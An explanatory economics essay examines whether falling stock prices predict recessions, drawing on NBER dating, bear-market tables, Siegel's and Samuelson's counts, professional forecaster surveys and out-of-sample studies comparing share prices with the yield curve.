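# Do Stock Markets Predict the Economy? The Evidence, and the Limits of Market Prices as Forecasts

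## How could share prices carry news about the economy?

Investors buy and sell shares, which are part-ownership of companies, on stock markets. Share prices change by the second as investors revise their expectations, and journalists, central bankers and ordinary savers commonly treat a long fall as a warning of recession and a long rise as a sign of growth to come. Share prices do have a real link to the economy, because shares are stakes in companies. But they can also fall for reasons that have little to do with output or jobs, as the arithmetic behind a share price shows.

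### What a share is a claim on

A share entitles its owner to a fraction of whatever a company pays its shareholders, for as long as the company lasts. Most of this money comes as dividends, which are regular cash payments, or through buybacks, in which the company buys its own shares. Shareholders are paid only after workers, suppliers, lenders and the tax office. When sales drop by 5%, wages and interest bills rarely drop as fast, so profits usually fall by much more than 5%. Shareholders therefore have good reason to worry about recessions.

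Economists value a share by adding up the payouts that investors expect and marking each one down for the wait and the risk:

P = Σ E(Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1, 2, 3, …

P is the value today, E(Dₜ) is the payout investors expect in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return they require for holding the share. The discount rate is the risk-free rate, which is what a safe government bond pays, plus a risk premium, the extra return that compensates investors for the chance that payouts are lower than expected.

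If investors expect a share to pay $5 next year, expect payouts to grow by 3% a year forever after, and require a return of 8%, the share is worth $5 / (0.08 − 0.03), or $100. Only about $21 of that comes from the first five years of payouts. If a recession wiped out next year's payout but left every later one unchanged, the share would lose $4.63, less than 5% of its value. If investors instead lowered their estimate of long-run growth from 3% to 2.5%, the price would drop to about $91. It would drop by the same amount if they kept their growth estimate at 3% but raised their required return from 8% to 8.5%.

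So a short recession by itself does little damage to a share's value. A large fall requires either lasting harm to profits or a higher discount rate. Someone who sees only the fall from $100 to $91 cannot tell whether investors have become gloomier about the economy, interest rates have risen, or people have grown more nervous about owning shares.

A single company's share price partly reflects its own good or bad luck, so forecasters usually look at an index, an average of many share prices. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large companies listed in the United States, each weighted by its market value, the price of one share times the number of shares. Wall Street labels falls in the market using round numbers that have no theory behind them. It calls a fall of 10% from the last peak a correction and a fall of at least 20% a bear market, as ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*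 (2026) explains.

The S&P 500 had a correction in the autumn of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, reported that the index closed at 6,918 on 20 November, more than 10% below its 6 October record, after seven losing days in a row. It gained 5.6% the following week, its best week since April 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). Most corrections don't become bear markets. A trading executive quoted by Lichtenberg counted 15 corrections since 1983, five of which did.

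The same news can push share prices in opposite directions by changing expectations about profits and interest rates. On 4 December 2026 a government report showed that US employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they had added in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Weak hiring is bad news for future profits, but it also eased traders' fears of a large interest-rate rise from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that both effects influenced shares outside the technology sector. Several homebuilders rose on the prospect of cheaper mortgages, and with an hour of trading left more S&P 500 companies were up than down. The index was down 1.5%, however, because a few very large technology companies had fallen sharply over doubts about the profits from artificial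 intelligence.

### What counts as a recession, and how late anyone knows

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, is the usual authority on US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee considers how deep, widespread and long the decline is, and an extreme reading on one criterion can make up for a weak reading on another. The downturn of early 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

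The committee identifies the months in which economic activity peaked and hit bottom (the trough). The time from peak to trough is a recession, and the rest is expansion. The committee has no fixed formula, but it consults six monthly series: personal income excluding government transfers, payroll employment, employment as households report it, consumer spending, sales by manufacturers and traders, and industrial production. For quarterly dates it also considers gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, and a parallel estimate based on incomes. Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The two definitions mostly agree, though the 2001 recession did not include two such quarters in a row.

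The indicators do not always move together, which is one reason for caution. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) put GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026. It also noted that the labor market looked weaker than output and that consumer spending had been flat for two months.

The committee waits until it has no doubt, and so its announcements come late.

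| Peak | Trough | Length in months | Months until NBER announced the peak | Months until NBER announced the trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The average delay for a peak is a little over seven months. In 1991 and 2020, the committee announced the start of a recession that had already ended. A signal can therefore be useful without any foresight. An indicator that turned in the month of the peak would have preceded the official announcement by between four months and a year.

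### Bonds and interest-rate futures

Most of the alternatives to share prices for forecasting the economy come from the bond market. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A government bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays. The yield falls when the price rises. The yield on the 10-year US government bond, or Treasury, was about 5% in early December 2026.

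The term spread is the yield on long-term government debt minus the yield on short-term government debt. It is normally positive. When it is negative, traders say the yield curve has inverted, which usually means investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates.

The credit spread is the extra yield on a company's bonds over government bonds of the same maturity. It widens when lenders grow more worried about default or less willing to bear that risk. In November 2026, the rocket company SpaceX had to offer 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale, Lichtenberg reported. Compared with a 10-year Treasury yield of about 5%, that is a spread of a little over three percentage points, assuming similar maturities.

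Interest-rate futures are contracts whose final value depends on a future interest rate. The final value of the main US contract is 100 minus the average overnight rate in a given month, so a price of 95.80 implies a rate of 4.20%. If the rate today is 4%, and the Fed will either leave it unchanged or raise it by a quarter of a point at its next meeting, then 4.20% is four-fifths of the way to 4.25%, and traders speak of an 80% chance of a rise. Contracts for successive months give a market-implied rate path. On the morning of 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026) reported odds of 92.6% for a quarter-point rise that month and 7.4% for a larger one. Such figures are true odds only if traders demand no extra return for bearing the risk.

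### Why shares might move first

Suppose that share prices fall in the spring and a recession begins in the autumn. Investors may have seen it coming. A share's value depends on future payouts, so anyone who expects a company's sales to weaken has a reason to sell its shares before that happens. Thousands of professional investors follow orders, hiring plans and shipping, and their trades combine some of what they separately know into the price. On this account, a fall in the share index can signal a coming recession without helping to cause it.

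Falling share prices may also harm the economy directly. Households whose portfolios shrink may spend less, and companies that can raise less money by selling shares may put off building. In November 2026, the people with the largest shareholdings told the University of Michigan's consumer survey that their finances had worsened. This hints at such an effect, but it doesn't show whether they spent less.

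Or shares and the economy may both be responding to something else, most obviously interest rates. When the Fed raises rates by more than investors expected, investors discount future profits at a higher rate, and share prices can fall within minutes. The same decision makes borrowing more expensive for home buyers and businesses, but output takes months to respond. Shares would therefore fall before the economy slowed, even if investors hadn't considered the economy at all.

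Real episodes mix all of these. ABC News's list of worries behind the November correction included lower earnings from artificial intelligence than its backers had promised and an expected Fed rate rise. The first is a forecast about profits, while the second would hurt both share prices and borrowers. We can't tell from a fall in the index alone how much each contributed.

The distinction matters for forecasting. If interest rates drive both share prices and output, a forecaster who already watches interest rates gains nothing by watching share prices too. If investors can foresee profits, share prices contain information that interest rates don't. And if a fall in share prices itself harms the economy, even a groundless panic could cause a slowdown, and the fall would appear to have predicted the slowdown even though nobody had foreseen it.

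### Share prices in the Leading Economic Index

Economic forecasters already use share prices. The Conference Board, a business research group, includes the S&P 500 among the ten components of its monthly Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the United States. Two other components come from financial markets: a version of the term spread (the 10-year Treasury yield minus the Fed's overnight rate) and an index of credit conditions. The remaining seven cover working hours and new orders in manufacturing, claims for unemployment insurance, building permits and consumers' expectations. The index turns about seven months before the economy does, according to the *Conference Board Leading Economic Index June 2026* (2026).

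The compilers multiply each component's monthly change by a factor. The factors are smaller for more volatile series, so that each component contributes about the same amount of movement, and they do not rank the components by forecasting power. In the technical notes that The Conference Board (2026) issued in March, the factor for the S&P 500 was 0.0418, against 0.2464 for weekly hours in manufacturing, because share prices vary far more from month to month than working hours do.

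The inclusion of share prices in the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index (LEI) doesn't show that they can forecast on their own. The Conference Board combines ten series because each is noisy alone, and they often disagree. In January 2026 share prices pushed the LEI up while building permits and consumers' expectations pulled it down. The combined index can also mislead. It fell by 2.6% in the six months to July 2025 and by another 1.3% in the six months to January 2026, yet GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.7% in the fourth. According to Econbrowser's figures, growth was above 4% again by the third quarter of 2026.

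### How to judge a signal

Testing whether share prices predict recessions requires deciding in advance what counts as a signal (say, a 20% fall) and how soon the recession must follow (say, within 12 months). Then there are three things to check.

The first test is how many recessions the signal catches. A recession counts as missed if the signal did not appear in the stated period. A rule could cheat on this test simply by signaling a recession every month.

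To judge a forecasting rule, we need to count both the recessions it catches and its false alarms, which are signals not followed by a recession within the stated period. A rule that signals a recession after a 10% fall in share prices will catch at least as many recessions as one that requires a 20% fall, but it will also give more false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either count because the economy is usually expanding. By the NBER dates, the six recessions since 1980 add up to 58 months, about a tenth of the whole period. A forecaster who said "no recession" every month would have been right about nine times out of ten while missing every recession. Six recessions are also very few cases for judging a rule, so one lucky or unlucky call changes its score a good deal.

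The third check is whether the signal adds to what people already know. If bond yields, hiring and orders have all turned down already, a fall in share prices may precede the recession but still be redundant. A fair test compares a forecast based on the other indicators with one that also includes share prices, ideally out of sample, meaning on years not used to build the forecasts. The test must also use the figures available at the time, because statisticians revise most economic data, sometimes heavily. In November 2026, they raised their estimate of third-quarter GDP growth by 0.9 percentage points. Share prices have the advantage of being available immediately and not being revised.

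## How often has a falling stock market been followed by a recession?

The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the best-known answer in a *Newsweek* column of 19 September 1966. Commentators had been citing studies in which market downturns predicted four of the last five recessions. Samuelson called this an understatement and said that Wall Street indexes had predicted nine of the last five, adding that the mistakes "were beauties". Popik reprints the passage in *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions*, and O'Toole (2017), in *stock market saying?*, traced it to page 92 of the magazine.

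We can check Samuelson's joke against two lists. *Stock Market Historical Tables* (Yardeni, Abbott and Quintana, 2022) gives every fall of at least 10% in the S&P 500 and its predecessor since 1928, and NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* gives the month in which each recession began. The last five recessions before Samuelson's column began in February 1945, November 1948, July 1953, August 1957 and April 1960. Between the end of the war and the column, share prices fell by 10% or more fourteen times. Five of those falls began in the year before a recession, two of them before the same one, and the other nine did not. The commentators were therefore right that market falls had preceded four of the five recessions (the exception was 1945), and Samuelson was right that they had left out the false alarms.

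No round-number threshold for a market fall gives exactly nine signals, but five right out of nine is 56%, close to the share of bear markets since 1945 that were followed by a recession. When the column appeared, the S&P 500 was near the bottom of a 22% fall. It hit its low 18 days later, and the next recession did not begin until December 1969.

### Siegel's count since 1802

The finance professor Jeremy Siegel made a much longer count. Siegel, in *The Behavior of Stock Returns Around N.B.E.R. Turning Points* (1991), treated a fall of 8% in an index of share returns as the signal. Of 41 US recessions since 1802, 38 came after such a fall. Another twelve falls were false alarms. Two percentages follow, if each of the 38 recessions had one alarm:

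Recessions caught = 38 / 41 = 93%

Alarms that were right = 38 / (38 + 12) = 76%

An investor who has just watched shares fall and wants to know whether a recession is coming needs the 76%, which is the share of alarms that were followed by a recession. The 93% is the share of recessions that came after an alarm, which is useful to a historian who knows that a recession happened and wonders whether shares fell beforehand. The two figures can differ widely. With another hundred false alarms, Siegel's signal would still have caught 93% of recessions, but only a quarter of its alarms would have been right. People who defend the stock market as a forecaster tend to quote the share of recessions it caught, while people who mock it tend to quote the share of its alarms that were right.

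Seven of the twelve false alarms came after World War II. Nine recessions began between 1948 and 1990, so even if the signal preceded all nine, only 9 of 16 post-war alarms were followed by a recession, or 56% again, compared with about 85% before the war.

The rule has performed worse since then. From 1991 to October 2022, the S&P 500 fell by at least 10% fourteen times, and only three of those falls began within a year of a recession. The comparison is rough because the fourteen falls were counted from daily prices, and a monthly index would miss the shortest ones. Still, 8% is an unusual threshold, and it may have been fitted to the years it came from.

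Siegel also found that in the postwar period, an investor who could forecast the economy's turning points four months ahead would have earned an extra 4.7% a year, adjusted for risk. These forecasts would have been worth much less if share prices had already fully reflected each recession.

### Bear markets since 1945

The table below compares the S&P 500's bear markets, as listed by Yardeni and colleagues, with NBER's recession dates. The lead is the number of calendar months from the peak in share prices to the start of the recession. For the four recessions that began without a bear market, the table gives the nearest smaller fall.

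| Peak in share prices | Fall | Recession began | Lead in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1946 | 26.6% | None near | – | False alarm |
| 15 June 1948 | 20.6% | November 1948 | 5 | Hit |
| 5 January 1953 | 14.8% | July 1953 | 6 | Missed recession |
| 15 July 1957 | 20.7% | August 1957 | 1 | Hit |
| 3 August 1959 | 13.6% | April 1960 | 8 | Missed recession |
| 12 December 1961 | 28.0% | None near | – | False alarm |
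| 9 February 1966 | 22.2% | None near | – | False alarm |
| 29 November 1968 | 36.1% | December 1969 | 13 | Hit, if 13 months is allowed |
| 11 January 1973 | 48.2% | November 1973 | 10 | Hit |
| 5 October 1979 | 10.2% | January 1980 | 3 | Missed recession |
| 28 November 1980 | 27.1% | July 1981 | 8 | Hit |
| 25 August 1987 | 33.5% | None near | – | False alarm |
| 16 July 1990 | 19.9% | July 1990 | 0 | Missed recession |
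| 24 March 2000 | 49.1% | March 2001 | 12 | Hit |
| 9 October 2007 | 56.8% | December 2007 | 2 | Hit |
| 19 February 2020 | 33.9% | February 2020 | 0 | Hit |
| 3 January 2022 | 25.4% | None | – | False alarm |

Counting 1969, eight of the thirteen bear markets (62%) accompanied a recession, and eight of the twelve recessions (67%) accompanied a bear market.

The S&P 500 has had no bear market since 2022. It nearly entered one in April 2025, when it closed 18.9% below its peak, according to Buchbinder's *S&P 500 Teetering on the Edge of a Bear Market*. The correction of autumn 2026 has been shallower so far. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) put the index at 7,301.65 on 4 December, about 5.5% above its 20 November close.

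The size of a market fall does not show whether it is a false alarm. The fall of 1987 was a false alarm, yet it was deeper than those of 1948, 1957 and 1980–82, which all went with recessions. The false alarms also seemed credible at the time. In 1946, investors wrongly expected the end of war spending to do damage, according to A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Forgotten Bear Markets* (2018). The crash of October 1987 convinced many employers that a slump was coming, and Morningstar's *Do bear markets lead to recessions?* recounts that its columnist lost a job five weeks later. The fall of 2022 came as the Fed raised interest rates quickly.

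### How the score depends on the rule

Small changes to the rule change the score considerably. The next table shows the results for three thresholds and two time limits, using the same data and again measuring time from the peak in share prices. It excludes two falls of 10% or more that began during a recession. The count of 10% falls ends in October 2022, and the other two counts run to December 2026.

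| Fall required | Number of falls | Recession within 6 months | Recession within 12 months | Recessions caught, of 12 (6 months) | Recessions caught, of 12 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 8 (20%) | 13 (32%) | 7 | 11 |
| 19% | 18 | 5 (28%) | 8 (44%) | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 13 | 4 (31%) | 7 (54%) | 4 | 7 |

With a 12-month limit, the 10% rule catches every recession except the one in 1969, which it misses by a month, but two-thirds of its alarms are false. About half of the 20% rule's alarms are correct, but it misses five recessions.

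These percentages need a benchmark, because recessions also begin when share prices haven't fallen. For a month picked at random since 1945, the chance that a recession started within the following 12 months is about one in six. A 10% fall roughly doubles that chance, and a 20% fall roughly triples it. Large falls are therefore of some use in predicting recessions, at least for someone who can date the peak.

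Lowering the threshold from 20% to 19% adds five falls, which began in 1976, 1990, 1998, 2011 and 2018. Only the 1990 fall accompanied a recession. That fall was 19.9%, so a slightly larger one would have met the 20% threshold. Morningstar's June 2022 column applied a similar test to the previous half century and found that five of six bear markets (83%) accompanied recessions. With an 18% threshold, six of ten did, and two of those six recessions were mild. The column correctly concluded that the 2022 bear market was probably a false alarm.

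Analysts also disagree about where one bear market ends and the next begins. Hartford Funds, an investment company, publishes a list from Ned Davis Research with 15 bear markets since 1945 instead of 13. The list treats any 20% rise as the end of a bear market, so it splits both 2000–02 and 2007–09 in two. It also dates the start of the 1957 fall to August 1956, because share prices did not quite regain that peak before they fell in 1957. This makes the lead over the 1957 recession twelve months instead of one. Lists can also differ about recessions. Buchbinder's table marks the 2011 fall as recessionary, although NBER records no US recession that year.

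Because there are so few cases, choices like these affect the result more than they would in a large sample. Using respectable data, someone who wants to show that bear markets predict recessions can get 83%, and a sceptic can get 31%.

### Coinciding with a recession is not the same as preceding one

Some investors think the link between bear markets and recessions has weakened. The columnist Mark Hulbert wrote in MarketWatch's *Why economic health no longer dictates stock-market returns* (2026) that 84% of bear markets between 1900 and 1960 coincided with a recession, compared with 30% since 1960.

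Hulbert does not name the list of bear markets behind those figures, and the result depends on which list is used. On Yardeni and colleagues' list, six of the ten bear markets since 1961 (60%) overlapped with a recession, compared with six of the twelve between 1929 and 1960 (50%). By that count the link has not weakened, though the list leaves out the first three decades of the 20th century. Hulbert's 30% probably rests on a looser definition that includes smaller falls. TheDowTheory.com's *BEAR markets have been defined as* lists a dozen definitions, including a 1995 rule that counted a 13% fall if it had lasted 155 days.

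Part of any decline in how often bear markets are followed by recessions would come from recessions becoming rarer, not from investors becoming worse at predicting them. By NBER's dates, the United States was in recession for about a third of the months from 1900 to 1960 and about a ninth of the months since. In the earlier period, a bear market that began on a random date would have been far more likely to coincide with a recession or be followed by one.

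Coincidence is also a weaker test than prediction. A bear market coincides with a recession if the two overlap at any point, even if the recession came first and investors sold because of it. Hulbert's 84% could therefore be true even if the market never forecast a recession. A fall in share prices is a warning only if it was visible before the recession began.

### What investors could see at the time

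The stock market looks like a successful predictor of the 2007 recession only in hindsight. The S&P 500 peaked on 9 October 2007, and the recession started in December. At the time, though, 9 October was another record high in a year when the index had been setting records since the end of May. The peak became a signal only after share prices had fallen a long way from it, and the S&P 500 was not down 20% until July 2008, seven months into the recession.

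Morningstar's column found that in every recession-linked bear market since 1973, the market's fall reached 20% in the month the recession began or later. In the earlier cases, the index reached that threshold in June 1949, October 1957 and January 1970, between one and seven months after the recession had started. So a completed 20% fall did not give advance warning of any of the twelve recessions since 1945. The leads of up to 13 months in the table above are measured from the peak in share prices, which can be identified only in hindsight.

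The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that share prices have taken an average of 251 days, a little over eight months, to fall from a peak into a bear market. The eight hits in the table have an average lead of about six months.

A lower threshold helps somewhat. TheDowTheory.com calls a bear market when both the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, are down 16%. Its signal came five months before the recession of 1969 and three months before that of 1973. For the other eight recessions since 1957, it came in the first month or later, or not at all. A 10% threshold gives earlier warnings but also many false alarms. Share prices had fallen that far and hit bottom before the recessions of 1957, 1980 and 1990 began.

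Another way to remove the hindsight is to ignore peaks and measure how share prices changed in the six months before each recession. *The stock market is usually a poor predictor of recessions* (Tully, 2020) does this for the thirteen recessions that began between 1937 and 2007. The S&P 500 rose before six of them. It fell by more than 10% only once, before the 2001 recession, and the other six falls averaged 3.5%. Before the 2007 recession, the worst since the 1930s, it fell only 3.2%.

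The recession bands on the chart were also drawn in hindsight, and NBER's delays mean that a 20% fall in the stock market can come before the recession is announced. The S&P 500 was down 20% in March 2001, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* shows that the committee declared that recession on 26 November. The 20% fall came about five months before the announcement in 2008 and about three months before it in 2020. In 1982, the committee announced the recession on 6 January, and the market's fall reached 20% in February. A bear market is therefore better evidence that a recession may have started than that one is coming.

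### How professional forecasters have done

Share prices look less bad as a predictor when compared with professional forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which dates from 1968. It asks each forecaster for the probability that inflation-adjusted GDP will shrink in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* defines the index of that name as the average probability of a decline in the quarter after the survey. The bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that the survey does not ask for the probability of a recession, so the index is not quite a measure of that.

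Rekenthaler's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* counts an alarm each time the anxious index first rose above 30%. Eight of the ten alarms matched recessions, covering every recession since the survey began, and the false alarms came in 1988 and 2022. If timing is ignored, the S&P 500 had a worse record than the forecasters over the same period. Six of its eight bear markets accompanied recessions, and no bear market accompanied the recessions of 1980 and 1990.

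The forecasters' timing was poor, however. In August 1990, a month after the recession had started, they put the chance of a fall in GDP in the next quarter at 17.9%. By November they had raised the figure to 41.5%, but the S&P 500 had already hit bottom on 11 October. One of their better calls came in February 2001, when they put the chance at 32% a month before the recession began. In the twelve months before the forecasters' alarms, shares had lost an average of 7.3% after inflation. Rekenthaler also tried a 20% threshold, which gave earlier warnings of the 1980 and 2007 recessions but several more false alarms, a trade-off that also applies to stock-market signals.

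Forecasters also tend to underestimate how bad a recession will be. The French bank BNP Paribas cites an International Monetary Fund paper in which both private and official forecasters misjudged how far output would fall by a wide margin. The Philadelphia Fed has suggested a more modest use for its survey. Its *Are We in a Recession?* tests whether the forecasters' probability for the current quarter can show that a recession has already begun, while the official data are still incomplete.

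The survey's most striking false alarm came in 2022. The anxious index reached 47.2% in the fourth quarter, its highest since the second quarter of 2009, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. Participants in the Philadelphia Fed's separate *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected GDP to shrink at an annual rate of 1.0% in the second half of 2023. GDP grew instead, and there was no recession.

A forecaster who gives a 47% chance of a recession has not predicted one, and no recession should follow about half of such forecasts. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), the same panel still expected GDP to be 0.7% higher in 2023 than in 2022. The episode shows that agreement between economists and share prices is weaker evidence than it seems. Both were responding to the same inflation and interest-rate rises, and forecasters can also see the stock market.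 The S&P 500 reached its low on 12 October 2022, so an investor who waited for the November survey before selling would have sold after the bear market was over.

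## Do share prices improve a recession forecast, and do bond markets do better?

A 20% fall in share prices roughly triples the chance of a recession within a year. But counting such falls treats a 19% fall as no signal, and it cannot show whether share prices improve a forecast that already uses interest rates. Economists therefore use statistical models that estimate the probability of a recession from the exact size of a price change or term spread. These models let them compare shares and bonds on the same data at each forecast horizon.

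### Turning an indicator into a probability

Most recession forecasters use a probit model:

P(recession k months from now) = Φ(a + bX)

X is today's value of the indicator. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, −1 into 16% and −2 into 2%. The forecaster chooses the numbers a and b that make the actual history of recessions and expansions as likely as possible.

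The table applies the model to five months, with X as the term spread in percentage points and an invented value of −0.5 for both a and b.

| Term spread | a + bX | Probability of recession | Did a recession follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0 | −0.5 | 31% | No |
| 1 | −1 | 16% | Yes |
| 2 | −1.5 | 7% | No |
| 3 | −2 | 2% | No |

A forecaster who raises the alarm at a cutoff of 40% catches one of the two recessions and has no false alarms. Lowering the cutoff to 10% catches both but causes one false alarm in the three expansion months. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible cutoff, with the share of recession months caught on one axis and the share of expansion months with a false alarm on the other.

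The area under the curve is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen recession month a higher probability of recession than a randomly chosen expansion month. The example has six such pairs, and the model ranks five correctly, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect model scores 1. The score depends only on the ranking, so halving every probability in the table would leave it at 0.83, even though the model would then never put the chance of a recession above 25%.

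The forecaster adds share returns as a second term inside the brackets and checks whether the forecasts improve. The check has to be out of sample, because an extra indicator can never worsen the fit to the data used to estimate the model. In a typical test, the forecaster estimates the model on data up to early 1970, forecasts early 1971, then adds one more quarter of data and repeats this up to the present.

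### Share returns and later production

Some of the best-known evidence in favor of share prices comes from Fama (1990), *Stock Returns, Expected Returns, and Real Activity*, which tested how much of the movement in share prices economists could explain afterwards, rather than how well share prices forecast the economy. Growth in production explained 43% of the variance of annual returns on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and measures of the return that investors required explained 30%. Because the two overlap, together they explained about 58%. Fama left open whether that was good or bad news for the view that markets price shares rationally.

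Fama's data covered 1953–87. Schwert's *Stock Returns and Real Activity* (1990) extended the test to 1889–1988 and again found that later production growth explained a large part of share returns. The link was weaker with a newly reconstructed index of early industrial production than with the older series, so its estimated strength before the war depends partly on which production figures one uses.

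Both studies are good evidence that share prices respond to something real, but neither contains a forecast. A forecaster has to predict growth from share returns, and also needs to know whether the returns improve on a prediction based on recent growth alone, since booms and slumps tend to persist.

The record here is much weaker. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, reviewed 93 articles and working papers on forecasting with asset prices, including those of shares, bonds, currencies, housing and gold. They concluded that share returns are generally little help in predicting output, even without controlling for recent growth. One of the studies they cite for this is by Campbell Harvey, who was also one of several researchers in the late 1980s to show that the term spread did predict growth.

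In 1989, Harvey used the yield curve to forecast slower growth, but not a contraction, through the third quarter of 1990. The economy peaked in July 1990 and then went into recession. Harvey later argued that the curve had inverted only mildly in 1989 and had correctly pointed to a mild recession six quarters ahead. In Stock and Watson's view, the curve predicted the slowdown of 1989, which was not a recession, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait separately caused the recession of 1990. Such disagreements are hard to settle with so few recessions to study.

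### Shares for the next few months, bonds for the next year

Estrella and Mishkin (1998), in *Predicting U.S. Recessions*, ran the first broad out-of-sample comparison of financial signals. They used quarterly data on 27 indicators from 1959 to early 1995 to forecast whether the economy would be in recession one to eight quarters later, with forecasts starting in 1971. They scored each model with a version of R², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than giving the same probability every quarter. Out of sample, the score can fall below 0.

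| Quarters ahead | Term spread alone | Term spread and NYSE share index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| 6 | 0.141 | 0.120 |

One quarter ahead, the share index alone scored 0.161, more than twice the term spread's score. Two quarters ahead, it scored 0.077, a third of the spread's score. Adding shares to the spread clearly improved forecasts for the first two quarters, helped a little for the third, and made almost no difference after that. The gain was modest, but share indexes were the only indicators that consistently improved the spread's forecasts beyond one quarter.

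Most other additions made the forecasts worse. When Estrella and Mishkin added GDP growth to the spread and the share index, the forecast one quarter ahead improved sharply, but the forecasts at all other horizons got worse. A model that uses many indicators to fit a few recessions picks up coincidences that don't recur in the next one.

The term spread may predict recessions so far ahead partly because it reflects Fed policy. When the Fed tightens, short-term interest rates rise relative to long-term ones, which narrows the spread, and over the following quarters the higher rates slow the economy. The spread could therefore predict recessions even if bond investors had no foresight. Estrella and Mishkin doubted that policy was the full explanation, because the spread kept its predictive power in models that also included direct measures of Fed policy. They thought that investors' expectations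 of inflation and future interest rates also contributed.

### Why an indicator's past success is a poor guide

Stock and Watson reviewed other people's work and also ran their own tests, using data from 1959 to 1999 on up to 43 variables from each of seven countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. They used each variable to forecast growth over the next four quarters and compared the errors with those of a benchmark that used only past growth. They then calculated the relative error by dividing the forecast's mean squared error by the benchmark's, so a figure below 1 means that the variable helped.

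The table gives their results for US GDP. The last two columns convert the relative errors into a typical miss in percentage points of growth.

| Forecast | Relative error, 1971–84 | Relative error, 1985–99 | Typical miss, 1971–84 | Typical miss, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Adding the term spread | 0.48 | 2.51 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Adding share prices, after inflation | 0.82 | 1.65 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
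| Average of asset-price forecasts | 0.76 | 1.01 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Before 1985, adding the term spread to a forecast based on past growth alone halved the squared error, and adding share prices cut it by almost a fifth. After 1985, adding either made the forecast worse. But the typical error of the term-spread forecast barely changed. The economy became much steadier, so the forecast based on past growth alone became hard to beat, while a model fitted to data from the 1970s kept predicting large swings.

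Other countries had similar reversals. In Germany the term spread's relative error rose from 0.51 to 1.09, and share prices helped before 1985 but not afterwards in Canada, Germany and Japan. Across all seven countries, Stock and Watson tested 211 forecasts from asset prices against the benchmark in both periods. Only 10% beat it in both, while 53% beat it in neither. About a third of the forecasts that succeeded in the earlier period succeeded again in the later one, compared with a little under a quarter of those that had failed. Knowing which indicators had worked therefore helped very little in choosing one for the future.

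Chance might produce such a pattern even if each indicator's link with the economy were stable, so Stock and Watson simulated 5,000 cases in which the link never changed. Relative errors still shifted between the two periods, but only about a third as much as in the real data. Standard significance tests also failed to screen out unreliable indicators. 44% of the variables had a statistically significant link with output, but only 12% beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead.

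Stock and Watson got better results by discarding the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the rest, which doesn't require knowing which indicator is about to work. For US GDP after 1985, the average only matched the benchmark, but it avoided the term spread's large errors. For US industrial production two years ahead, its error relative to the benchmark was 0.55 before 1985 and 0.90 afterwards. Averaging helps because indicators tend to fail at different times. When Stock and Watson included the term spread in every growth forecast, averaging helped less because the forecasts then shared a weakness.

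Stock and Watson attribute the instability to changes in economic policy, in financial institutions and in the kind of shock that hits the economy. They had seen it in their own recession index, which relied on interest rates and missed the downturn of 1990. When they examined the failure in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators* (1992), they checked 45 indicators and found that almost all had missed the downturn too. The few that did not had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Fichtner and Joebges (2024), in *Stock Market Returns and GDP Growth*, still described the evidence on share prices and growth as inconclusive, and noted that earlier studies had found a weaker link since the 1980s.

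### Forecasting recessions after 1985

The term spread's poor record on growth after 1985 is compatible with its reputation as a recession signal. A model can assign its highest recession probabilities to the right months and still be badly wrong about how fast the economy will grow. The yield curve inverted before the 2001 recession, for example, but the forecast from Stock and Watson's growth model fell only from 3.3% to 1.9%.

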